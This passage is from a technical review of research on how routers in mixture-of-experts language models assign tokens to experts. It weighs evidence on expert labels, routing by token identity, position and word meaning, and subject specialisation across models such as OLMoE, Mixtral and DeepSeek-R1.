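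The labels for the most specialised experts may accurately describe what those experts do at their peaks, but they can't be complete. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends one token in 16 to the average expert, and far less than a sixteenth of ordinary text is about Iranian administrative geography. Unless the router hardly uses the expert with that label, most of the expert's tokens must be about something else. The same holds for the role-playing expert in OLMoE, where the average share is one token in eight.

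How much this matters depends on how much the expert writes outside its strongest passages. A label for those passages captures most of the expert's effect on the model if it writes almost nothing elsewhere, but misses most of that effect if it writes moderately on thousands of other tokens. Researchers could check by adding up $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ over all the tokens an expert receives and measuring what fraction comes from passages that fit its label, but neither paper reports this figure.

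The stricter test has its own bias, because an expert that takes one token in eight will run somewhere in most passages unless they are very short. Passages where it never runs are therefore unusual and may be easier to tell apart. The comparison also matches RouterInterp's long descriptions with labels of only 3 to 12 words. Length can't be the only reason for the gap, because Lasy and colleagues also tried descriptions of any length, written from whole passages without SAE features, and these scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. But a description with several clauses has an obvious advantage when an expert has several roles.

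On balance, the evidence favours Lasy and colleagues on the input claim. Most experts in these two models receive a mixture of inputs that no short label covers. The output claim is still open. Their method does not examine experts' outputs, and the strongest evidence for task experts concerns outputs in selected passages. The output claim may well hold for a few experts, such as the one that closes LaTeX brackets.

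### The lower score on the larger model

It is unclear whether experts become harder to describe as models grow. RouterInterp scored 0.60 on a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.49 on one with 21 billion, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that routing in the smaller model is easier to characterise. But two models are too few to show a trend, and in the rerun of the Herbst method the larger model scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.31. In the original Herbst study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models labelled, also had the highest scores.

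The Herbst results do not establish the opposite trend either. They come from three models, and the one with the best scores also has the most experts per layer. Experts in a layer of 128 may have more distinctive peak passages than experts in a layer of 64, which would make one expert's snippets easier to tell from another's even if each expert still had many other roles.

For RouterInterp, Lasy and colleagues suggest SAE quality as a second possible cause of the gap. They trained their own SAEs for OLMoE but used public ones for gpt-oss-20b, and the public ones generally reconstruct the model's activations less well. Reconstruction quality alone doesn't explain the gap, though. The SAE for layer 15 of OLMoE misses 22% of the variance in the activations, more than any of the gpt-oss-20b SAEs used for the 0.49 score. Yet OLMoE's explanation scores stayed between 0.58 and 0.63 across layers.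 Within gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 has the worst reconstruction but the second-best explanation score.

A simpler explanation may be the number of features each description has to cover. The SAEs for OLMoE have 32,768 features for 64 experts, or 512 per expert. Those for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features for 32 experts, or 4,096 per expert. RouterInterp uses 45 features per expert in both models, which is about 9% of the per-expert number in OLMoE and 1% in gpt-oss-20b. Some of the extra features probably split the same concepts more finely, so the difference in coverage is likely to be smaller than these percentages suggest, though the test was still harder for gpt-oss-20b, the larger model.

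The larger model also has only half as many experts per layer. Each is almost three times as wide, so it could hold a more varied mixture because of its width rather than the model's total number of parameters. Kimi K3 has even wider experts and 14 times as many per layer as OLMoE, and neither comparison shows whether width or number would matter more.

Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B would make a better pair, since both select 8 of 128 experts. Researchers could train SAEs of the same size and similar quality for both, use the same scoring rule, and report scores for the strongest passages separately from scores for all routed tokens. The larger model's experts would still be bigger, but the number of experts and the sparsity of routing would not explain a difference in scores. Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for four OLMoE layers in about two hours on a single A100 graphics processor,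 so the work takes little compute at small scale. Running a 235-billion-parameter model to collect activations would take far more, and neither team has tried it.

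## Routing by token identity and by position

A description of an expert helps an auditor most when it names a concept. But the router might select experts mainly by the current token's identity (token-level routing) or its position in the text (positional routing). If routing depended more on token identity or position as models grew, large models might have experts that are easy to describe but whose descriptions are almost useless to an auditor. Most of the evidence for this concern comes from models with 4 to 47 billion parameters.

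### Token patterns in early models

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites early evidence of token patterns in expert routing from a 2017 study of a translation model with a layer of 2,048 experts, and from a 2021 table that describes experts by the tokens that most often come just before the ones they process.

*ST-MoE* (2022) gives a fuller account, but it traces tokens only through a model with 4.1 billion parameters, not the 269-billion-parameter model it introduces. The smaller model has an encoder, which reads text with gaps, and a decoder, which fills the gaps. Each half has six routed layers of 32 experts. In the encoder, at least one expert per layer specialised in the placeholder tokens that mark the gaps, and others mostly handled punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. The paper notes that these are selected examples and that many other experts had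 no clear specialisation.

For the placeholders, the paper also measured how widely the router spread them, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share that goes to expert $i$. An even spread over 32 experts gives about 3.5. The encoder layers scored between 1.2 and 2.2, which is equivalent to an even spread over roughly 3 to 9 experts. Every decoder layer scored 3.4, or about 30 experts. One training run therefore produced strong token patterns in half of the network and almost none in the other half. The paper suggests that this is because the decoder handled tokens in smaller and less varied groups, and training balanced the load within each group. Current language models have only a decoder and learn by predicting the next token, so neither half resembles them closely.

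A multilingual version of the model grouped tokens by function across languages. For example, it routed *for* and the French *pour* to the same expert. Token identity alone would not explain this grouping, because the two words are different tokens.

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that experts specialise in particular tokens regardless of context, which they call context-independent specialisation. They trained a family of models with 650 million to 34 billion parameters and looked mainly at the third MoE layer, where the router picks 2 of 32 experts for each token. Most experts showed little preference for any type of text, but each common token they plotted went mostly to the same few experts. This held for the token *ed* in both "preferred" and "led", and for *an* both as a word and as the start of "another".

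The lists of each expert's most frequent tokens look orderly. Expert 30 has *have*, *has* and *had*, while expert 31 has *can*, *will* and *would*. Expert 21 handles a lot of code and mathematics, and its list features the equals sign and the newline, so its apparent specialization in those subjects may come from their punctuation. However, *s* appears in three experts' lists. If a token always went to the same two experts, it could appear in only two lists, so context has some influence on routing unless the three entries are different tokens that look alike in print.

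The choice of tokens is a bigger problem. The suffix *ed* has much the same grammatical function wherever it appears, so a router that responded to grammar would also treat it consistently. A better test uses words whose meaning changes with context. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) used such words and found that meaning affects routing in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

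### How early the router settles

Xue and colleagues also argue that routing becomes fixed early. They compared saved copies of their 8-billion-parameter model, taken 200 billion training tokens apart, and found that the preferred experts for *ed* and *an* hardly changed, even though the team had reduced the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective along the way. They reason that an expert does badly on a token it has never processed, so if the router sends a familiar token to a new expert, the loss rises and training restores the earlier routing.

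*OLMoE* measured this over all tokens in a sample of web text, rather than for two tokens. For each token, it computed the share of the eight selected experts that matched the selection at the end of training. Random routing would give 12.5%. After 1% of training, or 20 billion tokens, the match was about 60% in the layers that settled fastest, and after 40% of training it was about 80%. The top-scoring expert took longer to settle. Routing therefore takes shape early, but a fair amount of it changes later.

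A router can stay the same while the vectors it reads come to represent more of the context, so early settling doesn't show that routers rely on simple properties such as token identity, which a model learns first. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, showed how little the router itself has to learn, at least in a model with 295 million parameters and four experts per layer. They froze a random router at the start of training and compared it with a learned router. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.81 with the frozen router and 9.91 with the learned one on Wikipedia articles in four languages, and 22.69 against 22.63 on English web pages. When they randomised the router again at every step, perplexity rose to 11.75 and 26.88. The model needs consistent routing, but the rest of the network can adapt its vectors to a router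 that never changes.

### Mixtral and OLMoE

Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, did not fit the token-level account well. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each expert ran on different parts of the Pile in the first, middle and last layers. The proportions were almost the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles, and slightly different only for synthetic mathematics problems. In text samples coloured by expert, the router seemed to follow syntax more than subject. For example, it sent the indentation in code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

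Consecutive tokens also had the same first-choice expert more often than the 12.5% expected under random routing. Across eight types of text, the rate was 14 to 15% in the first layer, 24 to 28% in the middle layer and 20 to 26% in the last.

These figures are evidence against routing by token identity in the middle of the network. Neighbouring tokens are usually different, so a router that used only token identity would repeat its choice of expert at close to the chance rate, as Mixtral's first layer does. The middle layer must respond to something that neighbours share, such as a phrase or a subject. Uneven use of the experts probably doesn't explain the difference. If one expert were the first choice for 20% of tokens and the other seven shared the rest equally, the chance rate would rise only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

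Xue and colleagues found strong token patterns in DeepSeek-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters, but not in Mixtral. They suspect that Mixtral was upcycled, meaning that its developers made the experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model, so the experts would have started out alike. *OLMoE* offers the same explanation for Mixtral's weak specialisation. If this is right, the weak patterns result from how Mixtral was trained and are little evidence about the effect of its size.

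OLMoE-1B-7B, trained from scratch, has stronger token patterns than Mixtral. Its developers defined vocabulary specialisation as the share of a token's occurrences that go to one expert:

$$V(E_i, x) = \frac{N_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

where $N_x$ is how often token $x$ occurs and $N_{x,E_i}$ is how often expert $E_i$ is the top choice for it. With 64 experts, chance is 1.6%. In layer 7, one expert was the top choice for every occurrence of *Armenian* and 92% of those of *Iran*. Another took 72% of the occurrences of *father* and 70% of those of *husband*.

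High percentages for words like these do not show that the router ignores context. *Armenian* nearly always occurs in text about Armenia, so a router that responded to geography would produce the same figure. Words that occur in all kinds of text are more informative. The expert for connecting words was the top expert for 46% of the occurrences of *So* and 44% of those of *And*. These rates are almost 30 times chance, but more than half of the occurrences of each word had a different top expert.

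*OLMoE* also counted which experts ran just before the model predicted a given token. In later layers, routing depended more on the predicted token than on the input token. The model has to use context to predict the next token, so this finding conflicts with context-independent routing.

Other work on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b also suggests that context affects routing. If token identity largely determined routing, a list of an expert's most frequent tokens would predict well when it runs. Lasy and colleagues found that such lists predicted much less well than their feature-based descriptions, though short lists also miss rare tokens. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in layer 1 of OLMoE whose label failed because the expert responds to what comes before a token. It runs on tokens that follow *up*, *off* or *we*, and its sample passages include "upholstered" and "Wehrmacht". Research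 on expert sequences suggests that routing in middle layers depends little on either token identity or position.

Routing still retains information about token identity. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the selected experts alone. But expert selections that reveal a token can also depend on its context.

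### Parts of speech

The widest comparison of models by size is about grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, ran 5,000 English sentences through six models with 7 to 132 billion parameters and recorded the selected experts in every layer. They used three measures:

- **Concentration.** For each part of speech, they found the $K$ experts in a layer that handled the most of it, calculated those experts' share, and subtracted the $K/N$ expected from even routing.
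- **Divergence.** They compared the mix of parts of speech in each expert with the mix in the whole sample, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Prediction.** They trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it passed through.

The table averages the first two measures over layers. The accuracies are for a network given only the top-scoring expert in each layer.

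| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Layers | $K$ of $N$ | Concentration above even routing (points) | Mean divergence | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 | 16 | 8 of 64 | 36.3 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3 | 24 | 4 of 60 | 32.2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16.4 | 28 | 6 of 64 | 34.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 41.9 | 32 | 2 of 16 | 36.0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
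| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 32 | 2 of 8 | 25.2 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| DBRX | 132 | 40 | 4 of 16 | 26.9 | 0.21 | 0.83 |

Routing is clearly related to part of speech in all six models. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of the punctuation. How the strength of this relationship varies with model size depends on the measure. The two largest models have the lowest concentration and divergence, but the smallest model has the lowest prediction accuracy.

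Differences in architecture could produce both patterns. The prediction network receives one expert number per layer, so it has 40 inputs for DBRX and 16 for OLMoE. Divergence depends on how many tokens each expert receives. An expert in DBRX or Mixtral receives a quarter of all tokens on average, so its tokens can differ less from the sample than those of an OLMoE expert, which receives an eighth. The concentration score also rises when some experts receive more tokens than others. If two of Mixtral's experts received 35% of all tokens, they would receive about 35% of the nouns even without specialisation, and the score would be 10 points above even routing.

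The results also don't separate grammar from token identity. Guessing each word's most common part of speech, with no routing information, gave an accuracy of 0.91, higher than any result from expert paths. Antoine and colleagues point out that this comparison puts the routing records at a disadvantage, because they don't include the word itself. But the researchers split their data at random by token, so common words appeared in both the training and the test set. The network could have learned to recognise the path of *the* and predict its usual part of speech. Testing only on words absent from training would prevent this, and comparing the noun *run* with the verb *run* would show whether grammar affects routing when the token stays the same.

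### Position

In *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argue that routers use a token's position as well as its meaning. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B and two small Switch models, which have 8 and 16 experts per layer and send each token to one expert.

One of their tests asked whether the vectors that enter OLMoE's first router contain information about position. They trained a linear classifier to predict where in a 256-token sequence each vector came from:

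| Target | Classes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even position | 2 | 49.9% | 50% |
| Which half | 2 | 91.7% | 50% |
| Which quarter | 4 | 75.9% | 25% |
| Which sixteenth | 16 | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 256 | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Rough position is therefore available to the router, which is also linear. But the router may not use it, since it was trained to reduce the model's prediction error rather than to find position, as the classifier was. The test did not measure which experts the router selected.

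In a second test, which did use the selected experts, Bershatsky and Oseledets measured how many tokens in a row each expert stayed active. If an expert were active on a random eighth of all tokens, its runs would average 1.14 tokens. In OLMoE, the runs were longer than that, especially in the middle layers.

They then divided the text into blocks of $n$ tokens and counted an expert as active in a block if it ran at least once. According to their fitted curves, run length grew in proportion to $e^{0.074n}$ in OLMoE and $e^{0.131n}$ under random selection. The ratio of OLMoE's run length to the random one therefore halves with about every 12 tokens added to the block, so the extra persistence is mostly local. This looks more like neighbouring tokens sharing a phrase than experts having assigned positions.

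Bershatsky and Oseledets also plotted how often each expert ran at different positions, the most direct of the three tests. In OLMoE, the rates fluctuated around an average. In the Switch models, some experts were much more active than others over long stretches, but they suspect this could be because the models use a single expert per token or because of a software bug. Xue and colleagues report that some experts in OpenMoE prefer certain positions and that neighbouring positions favour similar experts, but they give no measure of how strong these patterns are.

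Position can predict which expert a token is routed to even if the router doesn't use position directly. Nearby tokens often belong to the same sentence and subject, so a plot that averages only a few texts will reflect the subjects of those texts at each stretch of positions. Documents also have a typical order, with titles or import statements near the start and references near the end. In many transformers, the first token of a sequence develops unusually large activations regardless of which token it is, and this could send it to a particular expert.

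Limits on how many tokens an expert may process have a similar effect. In OpenMoE, tokens routed to an expert that is already full skip it. Xue and colleagues found that this happens more often towards the end of a sequence, particularly in conversations and multilingual text. The Switch models also limit each expert to 64 tokens. A record of the tokens each expert processed could therefore show a strong position effect even if the router's choices did not depend on position.

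An experiment could separate these causes by moving the same passage to different positions:

1. Choose a passage and place unrelated filler text before it, using several fillers of 100 tokens and several of 1,000.
2. Record the experts that the router selects for each token of the passage, before any capacity limit applies, and leave out the first few tokens of the whole sequence.
3. Compute the average overlap $O_{\text{same}}$ between selections for the same token after different fillers of equal length.
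4. Compute the average overlap $O_{\text{diff}}$ between selections after fillers of different lengths.

The position effect is $O_{\text{same}} - O_{\text{diff}}$. If the overlaps were 0.80 and 0.78, moving the passage would change only 2% of the selected experts beyond what a change of filler does. The passage's words, syntax and subject stay the same, so they cannot produce the difference. Bershatsky and Oseledets did not run a control of this kind.

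### What would show a drift with size

To show that larger models route more by token identity, one measure of it would have to rise with model size. The published measures rarely match, even when they have the same name. In *OLMoE*, vocabulary specialisation is a percentage that rises with specialisation. Ternovtsii and Bilak use the term for an entropy that falls with it, and report 0.330 for a model with anchors and 0.366 for one with a linear router, so their numbers can't be compared directly with OLMoE's.

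A suitable measure would be the share of uncertainty about the top expert $E$ that disappears once the token $T$ is known:

$$U = 1 - \frac{H(E \mid T)}{H(E)}$$

$U$ is 0 if the token gives no information about the expert and 1 if it determines the expert. Suppose a layer uses 64 experts equally and spreads each token's occurrences evenly over four of them. Then $H(E)$ is 6 bits, $H(E \mid T)$ is 2 bits, and $U$ is 0.67. In a layer with 896 experts, as in Kimi K3, the same spread over four experts gives 0.80. Because $U$ rises with the number of experts, comparisons between model sizes are fair only at the same $N$. Rare tokens also inflate $U$, because a token that occurs only once appears to determine its expert. Researchers could estimate this error by shuffling the expert labels and recalculating $U$.

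They would also have to compare the same layers, since studies disagree about where token patterns are strongest. *OLMoE* found more vocabulary specialisation in later layers. *Self-Routing* (2026) similarly describes noisy early layers and stable token patterns from the middle onwards, though it tests an unusual router that takes its scores directly from part of the token's vector. Xue and colleagues saw no significant difference between layers. In three of the six models that Antoine and colleagues studied, early layers held more information about part of speech than late ones.

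None of these studies compares several sizes of one model family using the same measure, number of experts and training data, though other studies may. The study of parts of speech comes closest, but its six models differ in family, $N$, depth and data.

The existing evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that routing depends more on token identity as models grow. The clearest token patterns come from models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, while the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral has weak ones, and meaning affects routing in DeepSeek-R1. These results would suggest that token identity matters less in larger models, but Mixtral has few experts and may have been upcycled, so it is a poor guide to the effect of size. There is even less evidence about position, because the main study covers only OLMoE and two smaller models.

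The OpenMoE models are a good starting point for a better test. The 8- and 34-billion-parameter versions both select 2 of 32 experts, but the smaller one trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and the larger on only 200 billion, with a different share of code. Researchers could reduce the difference in token count by using a copy of the smaller model saved after 200 billion tokens. The pair of Qwen3 models suggested in the previous section would extend the comparison to a larger size if their training data were similar enough. Measuring $U$ and the position effect requires only routing records, so it would take much less work than training SAEs for either model.

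## Routing by word meaning in very large models

The clearest test of whether a router responds to meaning is to keep a word the same and change its meaning. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Matthew Olson and colleagues at Intel Labs ran this test on six models with 16 to 671 billion parameters. The largest was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so it also selects 8 of 256 routed experts per layer. This is the main direct study of meaning in routing at frontier scale, and it suggests that meaning affects routing more in larger models.

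### The word-sense test

In "you must carry your camping gear", the verb means to transport something. In "sound carries well over water", it means to travel. Olson and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of sentences from Words-in-Context, a public dataset in which the two sentences of a pair use a target word either in the same sense or in different senses. The test works as follows:

1. Give the model one of the sentences and ask it to define the target word in that context. Start the model's reply for it, so that the text ends with the target word.
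2. Record which experts the router selects in each layer.
3. Do the same with the other sentence, and count the experts that the two selections share.
4. Compare the average count for same-sense pairs with the average for different-sense pairs.

If routing depended only on the current token, the two averages would be about equal.

Raw counts are hard to compare across models, because two random selections share more experts in some models than in others. Each of the $K$ experts in the first selection has a $K/N$ chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is $K^2/N$ if the router uses all experts equally. Olson and colleagues subtract this from the observed overlap $o$ and rescale:

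$$\text{score} = \frac{o - K^2/N}{K - K^2/N}$$

A score of 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical selections. Chance overlap is $8^2/256 = 0.25$ experts in R1 and $2^2/8 = 0.5$ in Mixtral. If two selections in R1 share four of eight experts, the score is $3.75/7.75 \approx 0.48$. If two selections in Mixtral share one of two, the score is $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$. Sharing half the experts scores higher in R1 because it is less likely to happen by chance.

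This test has a weakness, because sentences that share a word sense are also likely to share a topic. Two sentences about money banks will both tend to mention loans and accounts, and the router could respond to those words instead of to the sense of *bank*. A second test avoids this problem by changing only the target word. For example, *glorious* in "My last show was glorious!" is replaced with either the near-synonym *splendid* or *notable*, which has a different meaning. In all six models, the original word shared more experts with the near-synonym than with the other replacement.

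The second test also has a weakness, because a word with a different meaning may fit the sentence badly. In another of the paper's examples, *forgive* in "Will you forgive me today" becomes *absolve* or *efface*. Hardly anyone would use *efface* there, so the router might treat it differently because it is unexpected. But awkward substitutes can't explain the first test's result, and since topic can't explain the second, some sensitivity to meaning is the simplest explanation for both.

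### Less than half an expert in eight

The difference between same-sense and different-sense pairs was statistically significant in every model ($p < 0.001$) but small. Olson and colleagues plot the gap in scores on an axis that runs from 0 to 0.06 and don't give exact values. The last column of this table shows how many experts a gap of 0.06 corresponds to.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | $K$ of $N$ | Chance overlap | Experts equal to a gap of 0.06 |
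|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 6 of 64 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 | 2 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 | 2 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 | 1 of 128 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 8 of 256 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Averaged over R1's layers, changing a word's sense replaces less than half an expert out of the eight selected. The effect is larger in the middle layers, most clearly in R1. The curves for the two Llama models are much noisier because those models select only one routed expert per layer, so two sentences either share that expert or share none.

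Most of the overlap does not depend on the sense of the word. Scores for the two DeepSeek models in the first test are between roughly 0.4 and 0.8 whether or not the sense matches, or about 3.4 to 6.5 shared experts in R1. Some of this overlap comes from the target word and some from the prompt, which is the same for every sentence.

This helps reconcile the study with *Semantic Parallelism* (2025), a paper on running MoE models efficiently. It reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B send a given token to a narrow and stable set of experts across very different contexts. V2-Lite is also one of the six models Olson and colleagues studied. A router can send a word to mostly the same experts everywhere and still occasionally swap one when the meaning changes.

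Asking for a definition may also make the gap larger than it would be in ordinary text. The model has to work out the sense of the word before it can define it, and the vector at that point probably contains a lot of information about the words of the definition. Routing in OLMoE's later layers depended more on the predicted token than on the input token, so some of the gap may reflect what the model is about to write. Recording the routing of the same words in ordinary text would show how much.

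### Does the effect grow with size?

Olson and colleagues conclude that larger models generally route more by meaning. They note one exception, Llama-4-Scout, which shows a pronounced effect despite being one of the smaller models. Because the comparison covers only six models, this exception considerably weakens the evidence for the trend.

R1 also differs from Mixtral in many ways besides size. It has 32 times as many experts per layer, and it was trained on different data and with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The prompts differed too, because R1's reply began as a train of thought about what the word might mean, while the other models' replies began by introducing a definition.

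The number of experts could produce a larger gap by itself. When a router picks 8 of 256 experts, several unselected experts usually have scores just below the cut-off, so a slight shift in the token's vector is enough to swap one in. A router that picks 2 of 8 has fewer experts near the cut-off, so the same information about meaning could change the selection more often in R1 than in Mixtral. Mixtral's scores are also high, at roughly 0.7 to 1, which leaves less room for a difference between the two kinds of pair.

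The correction for chance is imperfect too, because routers don't use all experts equally. If $p_i$ is the probability that the router selects expert $i$, the expected overlap between two independent selections is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

which equals $K^2/N$ only when every $p_i$ is the same and is larger otherwise. The difference can be considerable. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, recorded routing in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts like R1 but has only 35 billion parameters. In its layer 14, the most popular expert ran on 67% of tokens. That expert alone adds $0.67^2 \approx 0.45$ to the expected overlap, more than the 0.25 that the formula allows for all 256 together.

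This was an extreme case, since every token came from replies to one programming request. But the word-sense test also uses nearly the same prompt throughout, so R1 may use some experts more than others there too. Uneven use would inflate the scores for both kinds of pair, so it could not create the gap between them. It mainly makes the scores hard to interpret, and it slightly distorts comparisons between models.

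Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences. The two Mixtral models are the best matched, because both select 2 of 8 experts, but Olson and colleagues don't test that pair separately. The two DeepSeek models differ in expert count and training, and the two Llama models include the exception. Running DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the same prompt would show what the extra training contributed, and the Qwen3 pair suggested in earlier sections would help isolate the effect of size.

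A related measure barely changed with size in a similar pair of Qwen models. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each dataset's pattern of expert use differed from the others' across nine datasets from fields such as medicine, law and programming. Their score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so it would be 0 if every dataset used the experts in the same proportions. Averaged over the datasets, it is 0.50 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and 0.51 for that of Qwen3-235B. It is 0.33 for a later version of DeepSeek-R1, the largest model they tested.

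Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that scaling enables more specialised routing, citing Qwen3-235B's strong preferences for certain experts on medical and legal text. Their table shows slightly stronger preferences in the smaller reasoning model on both subjects, so a larger model does not automatically separate its inputs more sharply. These measurements can't rule out a trend towards sharper routing by word sense, because they cover whole subjects, which differ in vocabulary as well as meaning.

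### An autoencoder trained on one task

Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that specialise in kinds of reasoning. They had R1 take 100 steps in the "Reactor Lab" of DiscoveryWorld, a simulated environment where agents carry out scientific experiments. The agent has to find out how a property of some crystals relates to their resonance frequency, then use this to start a reactor. The team collected 200,000 tokens from R1's reasoning and answers, along with the layer 7 router's input vectors for those tokens, and trained an SAE with 28,672 features on the vectors.

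One feature was active on *Wait*, *bet*, *probably* and *attempt*, which Olson and colleagues interpret as R1 doubting its current approach. Tokens that activated it often went to the same few experts. Another feature was active on seven words, including *hypothesis*, *analyzing* and *scientific*. For all seven, the five most frequent experts were 11, 15, 81, 89 and 90. The team infer that experts in R1 also specialise by thought process.

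The other lists make this hard to accept. Experts 11 and 15 are also among the top five for nearly every token of a third feature, which is active on *UUID*, *formatted*, *restrictions* and the numbers 559 and 854. These two experts may just be chosen often in this layer, or they may handle several unrelated things. *Wait* and *wait* mean the same and would be treated alike if routing followed meaning rather than the token, but they share only one of their five most frequent experts.

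The sample is also very small for an SAE of this width, at about seven tokens per feature. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, which repeated every token about 600 times. The SAE could have memorised quirks of one agent's log, in which words like *reactor*, *microscope* and *crystal* recur. The experiment can show that some tokens with a shared feature also share experts in one layer during one task. To attribute this to reasoning, the team would need to know how often each expert runs on all tokens, and whether the same experts respond to doubt in a legal argument or a mathematical proof.

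### Context and meaning in other models

Routing can respond to context in models well below frontier scale. Ternovtsii and Bilak's "bank" example came from a model with about 80 million parameters, although it compared only one pair of contexts. Hayashi and colleagues made a larger comparison in a model with the same routing configuration as R1 and about a twentieth of its parameters.

They sampled 851 complete C programs from one request to sort an array, and grouped together the programs that compiled to identical machine instructions. When the same token appeared at matching places in two programs from one group, the selections overlapped by the equivalent of about 6.3 of eight experts. When the same token appeared in programs from different groups, the overlap was about 5.2. Different surroundings therefore changed roughly one more expert in eight, which is more than the effect of word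 sense in R1. But the surroundings differed in many ways, including the nearby tokens and the program's structure, so meaning would account for only part of this change.

Hayashi and colleagues also argue that context matters most in the middle layers, but their evidence agrees with the R1 result less than this claim suggests. They base the claim on pairs of *different* tokens, which share the most experts around layer 14. When the token is held fixed, the difference between programs from the same group and programs from different groups is widest in layer 38 of 40, among the eight layers they tabulate. This second comparison is more relevant here because it is more like the word-sense test.

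Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, recorded which experts ran when gpt-oss and Qwen3 models produced a particular token, such as the marker that ends a reply, across 64 attempts at each problem. For a Qwen model on ten mathematics problems, an attempt's closest matches in expert use came from a different problem less than 5% of the time. In a gpt-oss model, the experts that ran at the start of the final answer also showed whether the user had asked for low, medium or high reasoning effort, with less than 1% confusion between the settings.

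These results show that routing carries a lot of information about context, but they are weaker evidence that it reflects meaning, because attempts at the same problem share a prompt and much of their wording. The team also held fixed the token that the model *produced*, but the routing for that prediction happens while the model processes the previous token. That previous token could vary from problem to problem, so token identity may account for part of the result.

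No comparable word-sense test seems to exist for Kimi K2 or K3, DeepSeek-V4 or gpt-oss-120b. The method would be easy to apply to these models, since it needs only records of which experts each token is routed to. In K3, which selects 16 of 896 experts, two tokens would share an average of $16^2/896 \approx 0.29$ experts by chance if all experts were used equally.

### From a set of experts to a single one

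The word-sense test compares whole sets of experts. A router can give each sense its own set while reusing each expert across many senses, so even a large, well-controlled effect of word meaning on routing would not show that any single expert corresponds to one meaning.

Suppose that a layer with 256 experts assigned a different set of eight to each of 10,000 word senses. There are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible sets, far more than it would need. The layer would distinguish every sense, but each expert would still serve about 312 senses on average (10,000 × 8/256). Those senses could be closely related or have nothing in common, and one could not tell which from the overlap score.

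*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that a colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through different sequences of experts depending on whether it belongs to a Python type annotation, introduces what follows, or separates hours from minutes. The individual experts still respond to unrelated concepts, but Lasy and colleagues argue that routing can be sensitive to meaning despite this.

To find out whether each expert in R1 receives related inputs, researchers would need to start from an expert instead of a word. They could take each expert that separates two senses of some word, list the other word senses on which it runs, and test whether these are more closely related than a random list drawn from the same layer. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* proposes a measure with a similar aim, a Semantic Specialization Index based on SAE features.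 To use it on R1, researchers would need SAEs trained on far more varied text than one agent's notes about a reactor.

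## How subject domains are divided among experts

Auditing how a model handles virology would be easier if each layer had virology experts, or at least medical ones. Experts' sensitivity to word senses doesn't guarantee that they specialize by subject. Three studies from 2026 examine subject specialization directly, mostly in models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They measure different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their titles and abstracts.

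### Experts that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that stay important whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each layer, their procedure is:

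1. Record the weight that the router gives each expert at the last token of every question, and average it over each domain.
2. Rank the experts within each domain by this average.
3. Keep the experts that rank in the top $K$ in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
4. Compute each remaining expert's average rank and the variance of its rank across domains. Drop an expert if another one beats it on both.

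They call the experts that are left the standing committee.

| Model | Routed layers | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 |
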